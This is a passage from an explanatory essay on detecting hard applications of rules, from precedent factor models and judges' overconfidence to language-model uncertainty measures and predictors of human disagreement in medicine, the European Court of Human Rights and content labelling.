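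A short calculation shows how quickly precedents lose their force. Suppose a precedent has *a* factors that support its verdict, and *b* of the *m* factors in the vocabulary that could oppose it. A new case must have all *a* supporting factors and none of the *m* − *b* opposing factors that the precedent lacked. The other factors can vary freely, so the precedent forces a verdict in a share of

2^−(*a* + *m* − *b*)

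of all possible descriptions. The banned car has two supporting factors and no opposing ones. If the office recognises no factors in favour of permission, this precedent covers a quarter of all descriptions. If it recognises two, the share is 1 in 16, and if it recognises 13, the share is 1 in 32,768. Real cases are not spread evenly over the possible descriptions, so a precedent will usually cover more of them than this. But every new factor that could favour permission, and that the car lacked, halves the share.

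The next table shows the effect on five cases when the banned car is the only precedent. The small vocabulary contains "motorised", "heavy" and "noisy". The medium one adds "emergency" and "display only". The large one also adds "lives nearby" and "short stay", both of which could favour permission. We assume that only the memorial truck is a hard application.

| Case | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
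| Noisy lorry | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Ambulance on a call | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Memorial truck | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Neighbour's car | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Car stopping for a minute | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Recall | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | No flags | 50% | 25% |

With the small vocabulary, the test misses the only hard application and also requires banning the ambulance, which hardly anybody would defend. With the large vocabulary, it flags everything except the lorry. An office that keeps adding factors will eventually flag nearly every case, because almost any two cases differ in some way that an advocate could mention.

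New decisions reduce the number of flags. If the office reviews the neighbour's car and bans it, that decision becomes a precedent, and the test will no longer flag cars just because their owners live nearby. But if one official rules on the memorial truck, later trucks on pedestals will also count as settled, even if half the town still thinks the official was wrong. This may be appropriate in a court system, because lower courts have to follow the decision whether or not they agree. For forum moderators or language models with no such duty, one past decision is weak evidence that the next interpreter will agree.

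Horty's other model, the *reason model*, lets each precedent cover more cases. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that it records which supporting factors the judge considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. Suppose the office banned the car because it was motorised, not because of its weight. Under the reason model, the precedent then forces a ban on a light motor scooter, which has the factor that justified the earlier ban and nothing new in its favour. The result model would not force this ban. But someone has to extract the reason from each decision, and lawyers often disagree about what it was. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* adds that the reason model reduces the problem of too many descriptions but is far from solving it.

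Its own proposal is to divide a case into issues and apply the precedents to each issue separately. An issue with two factors has only four possible descriptions. In its example, fewer than 150 precedents would settle every combination, even under the result model. In the park, twelve factors give 4,096 descriptions of a whole case. Dividing them into three issues with four factors each leaves 16 descriptions per issue, or 48 in total, plus eight ways of combining the three answers. But this works only if the issues are separate. If an emergency excuses noise but not weight, an office that considers noise and emergencies under different issues will miss the connection.

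A person can also add factors as new cases arise. In *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, Odekerken and Bex propose a classifier, developed with the Dutch police, that lets an analyst correct the factors behind a decision or add new ones. An analyst who sees the memorial truck can add "display only", and the program will then distinguish it from the car. But the analyst has to see the truck first, and a program that sends only flagged cases for review would have treated it as an ordinary vehicle.

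## Do hedged wording, low confidence or unstable answers reveal a hard case?

Measuring a case's distance from precedent depends on somebody having recorded the right differences between cases, but an interpreter's doubt may reveal a hard case without such a record. An official who hesitates over the memorial truck has noticed something odd about it, even if the park office has no factor called "display only". A program could detect this hesitation from words like "arguably", a low confidence rating, or a change of verdict when somebody asks again.

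This works only if interpreters feel doubt about the cases that divide them.

### Certain judges on both sides

Simon and Scurich (2013), in *Judicial Overstating*, observe that American appellate opinions habitually pile up reasons and present the decision as certain and as the only correct one. They consider whether judges overstate their certainty to make the courts look more legitimate, or sincerely see cases as clearer than they are because of how people reach decisions.

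The evidence is against the first explanation. In *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, Simon and Scurich (2011) showed 700 people three judicial decisions, each with one of four types of reasoning. In the later article, they report that laypeople thought better of judges who admitted in their opinions that both sides had appeal. Overstatement therefore doesn't seem to impress the public, although judges could still believe it does.

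An experiment by Holyoak and Simon (1999), reported in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, supports the second explanation. They asked undergraduates to decide an invented lawsuit. An investor posts a negative message about a software company called Quest on an electronic bulletin board. The share price plummets, the company goes bankrupt, and Quest sues him for libel. Each side makes six arguments. For example, Quest compares the internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, and the investor compares it to the telephone system, which is not. Before hearing about the lawsuit, the students had rated similar claims on a scale from −5 to 5.

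Of the 48 students in the analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for the investor, a split with an entropy of 0.995 bits, almost the maximum. Yet 75% of the students rated their confidence in their verdict at one of the top two levels on a five-level scale, and only 5% chose one of the bottom two. Their ratings of the individual arguments had also shifted towards the verdict they were reaching. Simon and Scurich call this the coherence effect, in which people who are deciding come to overrate the arguments for one side and underrate those for the other, until one verdict seems much stronger.

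The students' memories of their first ratings shifted in the same direction. If a park office asks its officials after they decide whether a case had seemed difficult, even honest officials may therefore answer wrongly. The office would do better to ask them beforehand.

Changes of verdict were not a reliable warning either. The case split the students almost evenly, yet only six of the 30 who stated a preliminary leaning later reached the opposite verdict. (Holyoak and Simon analysed these six separately, so they are not among the 48.)

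The students were not lawyers. Half of the disputed points concerned facts, such as whether the message caused the bankruptcy, so the lawsuit is not a pure example of a hard application. Professional judges might also know their own doubts better than students do, although attorneys with more years of practice were no better calibrated in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010). The study asked 481 American attorneys to set a minimum goal for a case that was due for trial and estimate the chance of achieving it. Overall they were overconfident, and asking some of them to think of reasons why they might fail made no difference. These attorneys were predicting the results of their own cases, so wishful thinking may have affected them more than it would a neutral judge.

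Even a judge who recognises her doubt may not record it. *Super-Dicta* (2025), a law review article, imagines a judge who thinks it is 50/50 whether a defendant's copying was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. She could rationally decide by flipping a coin. If the coin favours the defendant, her opinion will discuss fair use even though the coin decided the case. A program that reads the opinion will find arguments for the verdict but might find nothing about how sure she was. The article accepts that coin-flip cases are rare but argues that lesser uncertainty is common.

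### "Clearly" as a warning

A program can easily count *intensifiers*, words such as "clearly", "obviously" and "very" that strengthen the words around them, but such confident wording can accompany hard cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Stetson University law professor Lance Long studied the opinions of state and federal appellate judges and found that they were most likely to use intensifiers in dissents and in a majority's replies to dissents. Judges write these passages when a colleague has defended the other verdict.

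Counting intensifiers adds little as a flag in these cases, though, because a dissent already shows that judges disagreed. The count would be more useful if it also revealed hidden disagreement in unanimous opinions or in a forum moderator's notes, but Long's finding doesn't establish that it does. Judges may use intensifiers simply because they are arguing with somebody in particular.

Lawyers' briefs are more promising in one respect, since they are filed before the decision. *Intensifiers Part 1*, a guide to legal writing, describes Long and William Christensen's 2008 study of US Supreme Court briefs. Briefs with more intensifiers were more often on the losing side, especially those from the party that had appealed. Long and Christensen did not claim that the words caused the losses.

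But a losing argument is not necessarily a close one. The Volokh Conspiracy advises readers who find an intensifier in an opponent's brief to ask whether it signals "a weak or close argument". A high count of intensifiers in one side's brief could therefore reflect a close argument, which suggests a hard application, or a hopeless one, which suggests a settled application.

If judges write confidently out of professional habit, a hedge such as "on balance" or "the question is difficult" may be a good sign of a hard case, because the judge has departed from that habit. Flagging cases by their hedges could have high precision, but it would have low recall if most judges who decide hard cases write as though the cases were easy. These studies don't give a rate for either.

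### How much of a disagreement can one person feel?

A calculation shows how much a single interpreter's doubt can reveal. Suppose that half of all park officials are 97% sure that the rule bans skateboards, and the other half are 97% sure that it allows them. If we pick an official at random, the chance of either verdict is 50%, which is 1 bit of entropy. The entropy of one official's own belief is

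−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits.

The remaining 0.81 bits come from differences between officials. Inoshita and Ueno used the same subtraction to separate two kinds of uncertainty in a group of networks. The office cannot measure the differences between officials by questioning only one, however carefully. It has to ask another official or a different model.

A little doubt may still be enough for a flag, which only has to rank hard cases above settled ones. If the same official is 99.9% sure that the rule bans a family car, the entropy of that belief is 0.01 bits, and any threshold between 0.01 and 0.19 separates the car from the skateboard. Overconfidence doesn't ruin the signal unless the official is as sure about the skateboard as about the car, which is roughly how the coherence effect would make the official feel.

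### Measuring a language model's doubt

Three measures are in common use for language models.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a *token probability* to every possible next token. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no", a program can read the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence in that verdict. For a longer answer *y* to a question *x*, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens and takes the negative logarithm, −log *p*(*y* | *x*), as the uncertainty. This can mislead, because if a model strongly favors one verdict but could phrase it in fifty ways, each phrasing will have a low probability.

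*Semantic entropy* avoids the problem of phrasing:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting it choose its words at random according to their probabilities.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model usually does this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*.

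If a skateboard is banned in seven of ten answers, whatever their wording, and allowed in the other three, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. When the method is applied to rules, the program that groups the answers should compare only their verdicts. Otherwise it might put "banned, because it has wheels" and "banned, because it endangers walkers" in different groups, since neither implies the other.

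*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model reports when asked. In one version, the model receives the question and its own answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. This is a slightly odd question for a hard application, where competent people defend more than one answer. A model could assign a high probability to its own reading and also predict that many people reject it.

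The invented numbers below compare people's verdicts with a model's. "Perambulator" is an old word for a pram. We assume everyone would allow a pram in the park, but the model is unsure what the word means.

| | People who would ban it | Model's probability of a ban | Entropy, people | Entropy, model | Chance that ten answers include both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 100% | 99.9% | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
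| Skateboard | 50% | 97% | 1 | 0.19 | 26% |
| Delivery robot | 50% | 60% | 1 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Perambulator | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0.97 | 99% |

The model's entropy is as high for the perambulator as for the robot, because entropy measures any kind of doubt, including ignorance of a word. The skateboard's entropy is higher than the car's, but a program that sees only ten sampled answers can miss this, because about 75% of the time all ten give the same verdict. It would need about 100 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one different verdict. Token probabilities would show the difference immediately, if the operator has access to them.

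Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme reported in 2025 that leading language models sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the same legal question again. This is a good reason not to rely on a single answer. But to use instability as a flag for hard cases, an operator would also need to know that models change their answers more often on questions that divide lawyers than on questions that are hard only for the models. Finding this out requires lawyers' verdicts on the same questions.

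### Unclear questions, confident answers

Most tests of these measures concern factual questions, not rules. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one correct answer, the second has several, and the third lacks information the reader would need. For example, one clear question is which football club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup, and the unclear version is which club first won "all three of those tournaments".

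Goloburda and colleagues put the questions to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and computed 16 measures of uncertainty. Three of the models never pointed out that a question was unclear, and the highest rate among the others was 3.5%. The prompt probably explains some of this, because it told the models to reply in one sentence and give only the answer. The researchers acknowledge that different instructions could raise the rate.

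The uncertainty scores were also too low for unclear questions, lower than for clear questions that the models got wrong. Goloburda and colleagues explain that a model can settle on one interpretation of a question and then answer it consistently and with high probability. But questions with several correct answers raised the scores, because the model spread its probability over all of them. In the park example, this would mean a low score for the disputed question of whether a skateboard is banned, and a high score for a request to name any banned object.

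This comparison means that a threshold chosen to catch a model's mistakes will tend to miss more of the unclear questions. It doesn't show that unclear questions looked as safe as clear questions the models got right, because the comparison is with wrong answers.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence seems to have reflected gaps in its knowledge much better than missing information in the questions. The researchers scored each measure of uncertainty by removing the most uncertain answers first and tracking how much the remaining ones improved. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means a random one. On clear questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855, the best of any measure. It scored 0.305 when unclear questions were added. Any answer to an unclear question counted as an error. GPT-4.1 answered all 539 unclear questions and got only 28 clear ones wrong, so the second score almost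 entirely reflects how well its confidence identified unclear questions.

Stated confidence did better with other models. On the same mixture, it scored highest of the 16 measures for Llama-3.3-70B (0.530) and Qwen-2.5-14B (0.528). For GPT-4.1, measures based on token probability reached about 0.42. The best measure therefore depends on the model, so an operator who switches models would have to test all the measures again. Goloburda and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The effect of that reasoning is hard to predict, since it might turn up more interpretations or lead to just one, as the students' did.

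*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) measured more directly how well a model's uncertainty identifies ambiguous questions. It used AmbigQA, a set of real search questions, many with more than one plausible answer. One is about the term for mixing up the letters of a word, which could be "dyslexia" or "anagram". With Llama-3.1-8B, six uncertainty measures, including token probability and semantic entropy, identified ambiguous questions with AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55.

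Their smallest dataset is more like rule application. It has yes-or-no questions on which evidence can conflict, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" This question isn't missing any information, but informed people could defend either answer. The six measures had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. This comparison used only 100 questions, so the differences between measures mean little, but none of them did well.

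The model's internal representations contained some information about ambiguity that did not show up in its answers. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these representations, it identified ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. The classifier needs labelled examples, and it did much worse on the conflicting-evidence questions, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60.

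Staliūnaitė and colleagues summarise a proof by Tim Tomov and colleagues about measures that compare a model's repeated answers or the answers of several models. These measures are guaranteed to track what a model doesn't know only if the question has no inherent ambiguity. On ambiguous questions, Tomov and colleagues found that the measures predicted errors hardly better than chance. The proof is about detecting ignorance, so it doesn't rule out a measure that detects ambiguity, but it helps explain why a high score is hard to interpret, as with the perambulator and the robot.

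### From incomplete questions to open-textured rules

Results about incomplete questions may not carry over to rules. Someone who asks about "those tournaments" has particular tournaments in mind and can name them, but nobody can complete the park rule this way unless the people who wrote it are available and agree about skateboards.

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They argue that this happens when models apply rules. Online platforms, for example, ask models to decide what counts as "incitement". In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue, instead of reviewing each book by hand, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". A person reviewing the books might have stopped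 to ask what the phrase covers.

Their argument is conceptual and gives no figure for how often this happens. It also doesn't show what a model's uncertainty scores would look like. A model could return a single verdict about a book while assigning the opposite verdict a probability of 40%, and a program with access to the probabilities could still flag the book. If the model assigns nearly all the probability to one meaning, neither token probabilities nor repeating the question will help flag the book.

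He et al. described the more fortunate possibility, in which a model switches between two meanings of "harm" from one occasion to the next. A model might well do this with some terms and always settle on one meaning for others. Unstable answers would then reveal the hard applications of the terms it switches on, but miss those of the terms it has settled.

### Small edits that avoid interpreting the question

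If a model gives the same answer every time, one can change the question slightly to see whether the answer changes. A common method is to have a language model paraphrase the question several times. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that paraphrasing removes the ambiguity the test is meant to detect. A model has to understand a question to paraphrase it, and to understand an ambiguous question it has to choose a meaning. The paraphrase then expresses that meaning more clearly than the original did. For instance, a model might reword "no vehicles in the park" as "motor vehicles are not allowed in the park". Every later answer would then permit a skateboard, and the case would look settled.

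Chen and colleagues instead make small edits by fixed rules that take no account of what the question means. Their method has four steps:

1. Apply every rule that fits the question. The rules replace a word with a common synonym from a dictionary database, expand or shorten contractions ("who's" and "who is"), add an opening such as "Hey so", or change a question word ("when" becomes "at what time").
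2. Have the model answer the original question and all of the edited versions.
3. Pool the answers and have a smaller language model judge how far each pair agrees.
4. Turn these judgments into one score for how spread out the answers are, and flag the question if the score is high.

A second version of the method uses the model's internals to find the words that most affect its answer, then edits those words. Companies often do not provide access to these internals.

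The researchers tested both versions on four sets of questions, two about text and two about pictures, using models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. The average AUROC for recognising ambiguous questions was between 0.61 and 0.64, depending on the model and the version. The comparison methods, which included semantic entropy and asking the model whether the question is ambiguous, averaged between 0.49 and 0.59.

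Pictures account for much of the improvement. On one of the picture collections, the first version reached 0.75 to 0.79. On text questions alone, the first version averages 0.59 and the second 0.58, compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for the other methods. One of the text collections had only 200 questions, so a single AUROC on it could be off by about 0.08 in either direction. The advantage on text looks real but small. Chen and colleagues suggest that it shrinks when a long passage accompanies the question, because the passage gives the model enough information to settle on one reading however the question is worded. Rules often come with long passages like this, such as definitions, guidance and statements of purpose.

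Their argument against paraphrasing has some experimental support. On the picture collection where the method did best, replacing the small edits with a model's paraphrases reduced the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. It also made the answers less spread out than they were with no edits at all, as the argument predicts. In another test, a language model carried out the same list of editing rules, and the AUROC fell on all four collections, by 0.013 to 0.04. The differences are modest and the tests used only small models, but all the results go in the expected direction.

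### Would small edits work on rules?

The method would need some changes to work on written rules, mainly because of synonyms. Swapping a word for a close synonym rarely matters in a quiz question, but a dispute over a rule is often about exactly that word. If a program replaces "vehicle" with "conveyance", more people might include a skateboard, and the answers would vary because the program had changed the rule. The edits should probably alter only the description of the case and the request for a verdict. For example, "Someone is riding a skateboard through the gate" could become "Hey so, someone's riding a skateboard through the gate".

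The score for spread also needs replacing. When answers fall into clean groups, the score that Chen and colleagues use equals the number of groups. That is sensible for questions that can get many different answers, like "When did the team win the championship?" But a verdict under the park rule is either "banned" or "allowed", so the score would be 2 for both a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split. Entropy distinguishes them, because it is 0.47 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

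Chen and colleagues examined the method's errors with the largest model on one of the picture collections, using the threshold that best separated ambiguous questions from the rest in that same collection. The method missed 164 of the 540 ambiguous questions. Nearly all of the missed questions were unclear about which thing they referred to, and in 69 of those the edits produced no more than two different answers. The model had apparently picked the most prominent object in the picture and kept answering about it. Similarly, a model that thinks of cars whenever it reads "vehicle" might give stable answers about a rule on vehicles even when the case is hard.

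The method also flagged 46 of the 180 clear questions. Almost half of these required counting, which was difficult for the model, so its answers varied even though the questions were unambiguous.

In this collection, 89% of the flagged questions were ambiguous, but so were three quarters of all the questions. If only 10% of the questions were ambiguous, the same recall (70%) and false-alarm rate (26%) would give a precision of about 23%. That estimate is generous for written rules, because its error rates come from the picture questions on which the method did best.

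## Can a model be trained to predict disagreement from the case itself?

Hedged wording and unstable answers reveal one interpreter's doubt, but an interpreter can be sure of a verdict that many others reject. Records of how several people judged the same cases are more direct evidence of disagreement. A model trained on these records could learn which kinds of case divide people, then estimate from a new case's description how likely people are to disagree about it.

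There are two ways to train such a model. Suppose that five park officials have judged each of 2,000 old cases. In the first design, a model learns to predict the verdicts, and a program turns each prediction into an uncertainty score. In the second, the program computes how much the officials disagreed about each old case, and the model learns to predict that number. The second model never predicts whether the rule bans skateboards, only whether officials will divide over them. (The rubric that Hall and Paschal trained on market disputes follows the second design, but it starts from the text of the rule.)

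Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, compared the designs on doctors' diagnoses. One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn doctors give different grades:

*U* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the share of doctors who give grade *k*. With two verdicts, this is half the disagreement score that Dong and colleagues use, so its maximum is 0.5.

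### Why a verdict model overestimates disagreement

The argument for the second design, direct prediction, depends on the fact that people often know more about a case than the model does. A doctor may know a patient's age, symptoms and medical history, while the model has only a photograph of the eye. The argument has four steps:

1. Some cases look identical to the model but differ in facts that people can see.
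2. A verdict model averages the verdicts over all these cases, then computes the disagreement score of the average.
3. A direct predictor computes the disagreement score of each case, then averages the scores.
4. The disagreement score is a concave function, which means that its graph curves like a hill. For any such function, the score of an average is at least as high as the average of the scores. The verdict model therefore overestimates disagreement whenever the hidden facts affect the verdict.

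Suppose the park's records describe some cases only as "a van at the gate". Half of these vans were ambulances answering calls, and every official let them in. The other half were delivery vans, and every official turned them away. A verdict model gives the next van a 50% chance of a ban, so its disagreement score is 0.5, the maximum. But the officials never disagreed about any of these vans, so a direct predictor gives the next one a score of 0. Both designs give 0.5 to a skateboard that splits the officials evenly, so only the direct predictor scores the skateboard and the van differently.

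This difference matters for finding hard applications, because an application counts as hard only if people agree on the facts. Anyone who can see whether the van is an ambulance can settle its case. Raghu and colleagues also calculate the size of the error, which is the variance of each verdict's probability across the hidden cases, summed over the verdicts. For the vans, the probability of a ban is 0 or 1 equally often, so each of the two verdicts has a variance of 0.25 and the error is 0.5.

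The proof compares ideal versions of the two designs, so it does not guarantee that a direct predictor will do better with limited data. But in simulations that hid part of each case, the direct predictors had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.56 to 0.69 for the verdict models. The researchers also blurred photographs of digits and gave the blurrier ones less consistent labels. The proof does not apply here because nothing was hidden from the model, but direct prediction still scored higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.76.

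### Second opinions on eye disease

The main test used photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors had graded each one from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. More than 20% of the images had grades on both sides of the threshold for referral to a specialist. The table gives AUROCs for several versions of each design.

| What the model had to identify | Verdict models | Direct predictors |
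|---|---|---|
| Images with high disagreement between doctors | 0.73–0.77 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Images with widely spread grades | 0.71 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Images whose majority grade differs from a later consensus | 0.78–0.79 | 0.80–0.81 |

The direct predictors did better than the verdict models on every test, but not by much. On the first test, the best model of each kind used the same internal representation of the images, and they differed by 1.5 percentage points.

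Noise in the labels probably lowered all of these numbers. Most images had only one to three grades, and two doctors can agree by chance on an image that would divide a larger group. For example, suppose 20% of images would split doctors evenly between two grades, and the rest would get the same grade from everyone. If two doctors grade each image, they will agree by chance on half of the divisive ones, and those images will be labeled as settled. Even a model that perfectly separated divisive images from the rest would have a measured AUROC of about 0.94.

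The consensus grades came from a smaller set of images, most with more than ten grades from individual doctors. For each image, three doctors also gave separate grades and then discussed the case until they agreed. The researchers ranked the images by how far the individual grades were from the consensus. The direct predictors reproduced this ranking about as well as a sample of five doctors' grades did, while the verdict models matched a sample of four. (The rankings based on samples used the consensus grade, which the models did not have.)

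These results also show why disagreement between doctors is an imperfect measure of how hard an application is. In one of the paper's examples, the individual grades varied widely, but the doctors who discussed the image agreed that there was no disease. If discussion brings competent people to one answer, the application was settled and some of the first grades were mistakes. A dispute about whether a skateboard is a vehicle, by contrast, may continue however long people discuss it.

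### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Votes at the European Court of Human Rights can be used to test whether a model can predict disagreement about legal rules. The judges vote separately on each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state is accused of violating. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2024) extracted the votes in about 11,000 cases from the court's public database. The judges split on 1,207 of the 17,604 pairs of a case and an article, or about 7%.

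Most cases that well-established case law does not cover go to a chamber of seven judges. In about 60% of the chambers' split votes, only one judge dissented. Some of these dissents may be weak evidence about the rule, because earlier research found that the judge from the accused state dissents more often than others when the court finds a violation.

The researchers trained LegalBERT, a small language model from 2020, to predict violations from the facts of a case and the list of articles in dispute. The training cases went up to 2016, and the test cases were from 2017 to 2019. The model scored 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones, using a version of the F1 score. The second figure is less certain because the test set had only 112 split votes.

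The model was therefore worse at predicting outcomes that divided the judges. To find out whether it also found these cases more difficult, Xu and colleagues used a measure called pointwise V-usable information. It compares two trained models, one that reads the facts of the case and one that receives a blank text:

difficulty measure = log₂ *p*(outcome | facts) − log₂ *p*(outcome | blank).

A high value means that the facts made the actual outcome much easier to predict. The average was 0.77 for unanimous votes and −0.12 for split ones, so the facts were slightly misleading on average when the judges split. Among the split votes, the measure was almost uncorrelated (−0.07) with the entropy of the vote, which is higher when the judges divide more evenly. But with 112 votes, most of them presumably with a single dissenter, the test could easily have missed a modest relation.

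This measure cannot serve as a flag, because it requires the outcome, which nobody knows yet. Suppose a model gives a skateboard an 80% chance of a ban after reading the case, and 60% without reading it. If officials then ban the skateboard, the measure is log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.42, which makes the case look easy. If they allow it, the measure is log₂(0.2/0.4), or −1, which makes the case look difficult.

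A program could have used the model's uncertainty about the verdict as a flag instead. Xu and colleagues decided against this because their dataset was small, unbalanced and spread over a long period, and because uncertainty scores reflect the model's ignorance as well as disagreement. The study therefore gives no AUROC for a signal that a court could compute before the vote.

### Training on vote shares

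A verdict model usually learns only from the winning verdict, so a 4–3 vote and a 7–0 vote give it the same training target. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the judges' vote shares. If six of seven judges found a violation, the model's target was 86% instead of 100%.

One model was trained on the share of judges who found a violation in each case. On split votes, this training reduced the average gap between that share and the model's predicted chance of a violation only from 41.0 to 40.7 percentage points. The model's F1 score on these votes fell from 53.7 to 46.2, although it rose slightly on a separate set of cases used during development.

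The small effect is not surprising, because about 93% of the training pairs had unanimous votes, which make the vote share and the winning verdict the same target. Most of the other targets probably moved only from 100% to 86%. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the law changed. A question that divided judges before 2016 may have been settled by the time of the test cases, so a model trained on the old disputes would predict disagreement in the wrong cases.

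Another adjustment, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number, here between 5.5 and 5.8, which pulls every prediction towards 50%. It reduced the gap on split votes much more, to 28.3 points, but raised the gap on unanimous votes from 25.1 to 37.2. The model became less confident about every case without getting better at recognising disputes. Because the adjustment leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, it could not improve a flag based on that confidence.

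### Key cases, respondent states and vulnerable applicants

Xu and colleagues also looked for features of a case that are associated with disagreement. They compared the average entropy of the votes in cases with and without each feature. They calculated entropy with natural logarithms, so a 6–1 vote scores 0.41 and a 4–3 vote scores 0.68.

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The court chose it as a "key case" | 0.50 | 0.48 |
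| The accused state has a "high reputation" | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The applicant is vulnerable | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The 17-judge Grand Chamber decided it | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The most surprising result is that judges disagreed slightly less in key cases. The researchers expected more disagreement because these cases, which the court selects each year, often raise complex and novel questions. The researchers suggest that the court gives the label after the decision and prefers cases on which the judges agreed, because a divided decision would encourage future applicants to build on the dissent. If so, the label partly reflects agreement, and the result is weak evidence about how novelty affects disagreement.

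The comparison also appears to cover only split votes, because including unanimous votes would make the averages about 0.03, not 0.5. If so, it shows how evenly the judges divided when someone dissented, but not whether a feature makes dissent more likely. Novel cases could produce split votes more often than ordinary ones, even if those split votes have slightly lower entropy.

Cases against high-reputation states (western European, Nordic and Mediterranean countries) had slightly more divided votes. The difference for vulnerable applicants is larger but less certain. It covers only cases under Article 3, which prohibits torture and degrading treatment. The printed test statistic also implies a *p*-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 reported. (For key cases it implies 0.014 instead of 0.002.) Xu and colleagues conclude that the judges disagreed mainly because of the social and political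 context. Vulnerability fits this explanation, since the convention does not define it and the judges do not explain how they recognise it.

The accused state and the applicant's situation, unlike the key-case label, are known before the vote, so a direct predictor could use them. Nobody has shown that this would work, and the difference between states is tiny.

### Language models as predictors of disagreement

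More recent work mostly concerns people who label text, for instance as hateful or ironic. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave language models the guidelines for such tasks and asked what share of people would apply a label. This resembles asking how many officials would ban a skateboard under the park rule. They computed the variance *p*(1 − *p*) from each predicted share *p* and checked how well it correlated with the variance of the human labels.

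They compared the prompted models with two much smaller ones trained on thousands of human vote shares. On hate speech, the better small model had a correlation of 0.55, while the best prompted model reached 0.46. The small model also led on three tasks about emotions in online posts. But on people's preferences between chatbot replies it had a correlation of only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted model. So thousands of votes do not guarantee a useful predictor. (The small models predicted vote shares, as in the first design, so the study does not test direct prediction.)

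In 95% of 120 comparisons, asking a model for a percentage tracked human disagreement better than asking it for a verdict ten times and counting the answers. Counting answers was better for predicting the majority's verdict. A park office that repeats a question to make its verdicts more reliable may therefore miss cases where people disagree.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which had been trained on problems with a single checkable answer. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models' predictions were further from the human vote shares in 82% of the comparisons. Forcing them to think longer rarely helped. Ordinary models improved when prompted to reason first, so reasoning itself does not seem to cause the worse predictions.

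A closer look at 40 items suggests an explanation relevant to written rules. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply in the same objective way. The ordinary model's output was more likely to account for people with different backgrounds. The reasoning models came from the older DeepSeek-R1 family, and newer ones may behave differently.

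Another study had found that the same kind of reasoning makes models better at judging how likely their own answers are to be correct. Ni and colleagues explain why this ability is separate from predicting disagreement. If 60% of people would apply a label and the majority counts as correct, a model that gives the majority's answer with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that item, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% who disagree.

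In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) trained a direct predictor of disagreement for content moderation. They took online comments that several people had rated for hate speech and treated the quarter with the most disagreement as the ones to flag. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, prompted to emphasise different concerns such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, judged each comment. The predictor learned from 200 comments how the copies' votes, confidence and reasons related to human disagreement.

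On 1,000 new comments, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.61 for one model's stated confidence. A simpler method scored 0.72. It sorts comments into four groups by whether the copies gave similar reasons and whether at least four of them agreed on the verdict. The researchers used human disagreement only to set its threshold. People disagreed most when the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, although people may also have lacked context for those comments.

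This is better than most signals based on a single interpreter, but it takes five model judgments per comment, so it does not predict disagreement from the case alone. The results also come from one collection of English comments, and the raters judged hate speech in general, not whether each comment broke a particular platform's rules.

### Predicting each person's vote

A model can also predict how each person would label a case and then count the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the distribution of people's answers or each person's answer. The tasks included recognising irony and sarcasm. One team gave a language model as many of a person's earlier answers as possible, asked how that person would label a new text, and combined the predictions into a distribution.

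In the park, this method could learn that one official always cares about noise and another about the literal wording. It could then predict a disagreement over an electric toy car even if no such car appears in the records. But the teams only had to predict answers from people who were also in the training data, so the competition did not test whether the method would work for a newly hired official.

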